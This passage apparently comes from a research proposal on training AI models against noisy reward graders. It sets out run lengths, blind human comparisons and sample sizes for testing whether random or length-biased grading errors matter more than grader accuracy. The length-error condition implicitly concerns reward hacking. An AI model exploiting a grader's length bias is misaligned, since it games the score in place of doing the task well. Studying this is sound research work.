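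The runs should continue past 1,000 steps, with evaluations at 200 steps and at several later points. They should include current models from at least two families and prompts written after those models' training data ended. It would also help to report error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, both best and final scores, and results for repeated runs, as *Checking the Checkers* proposes.

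Human raters should compare each noisy assistant's answers with those of the assistant trained without added errors, in random order and without knowing which assistant wrote which. To detect a net difference of 4 points, each comparison needs about 2,500 prompts. Twelve conditions at three stages of training would require 90,000 judgements, more than seven times as many as Frick and colleagues collected.

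A smaller version, using 15,000 judgements, could compare only random errors with length errors while holding accuracy at 75% and variance constant. If the assistant trained with random errors kept improving while the one trained with length errors peaked and declined, the kind of error would matter more than the accuracy figure. If the two stayed level past 1,000 steps, accuracy would be a better guide than its critics believe.
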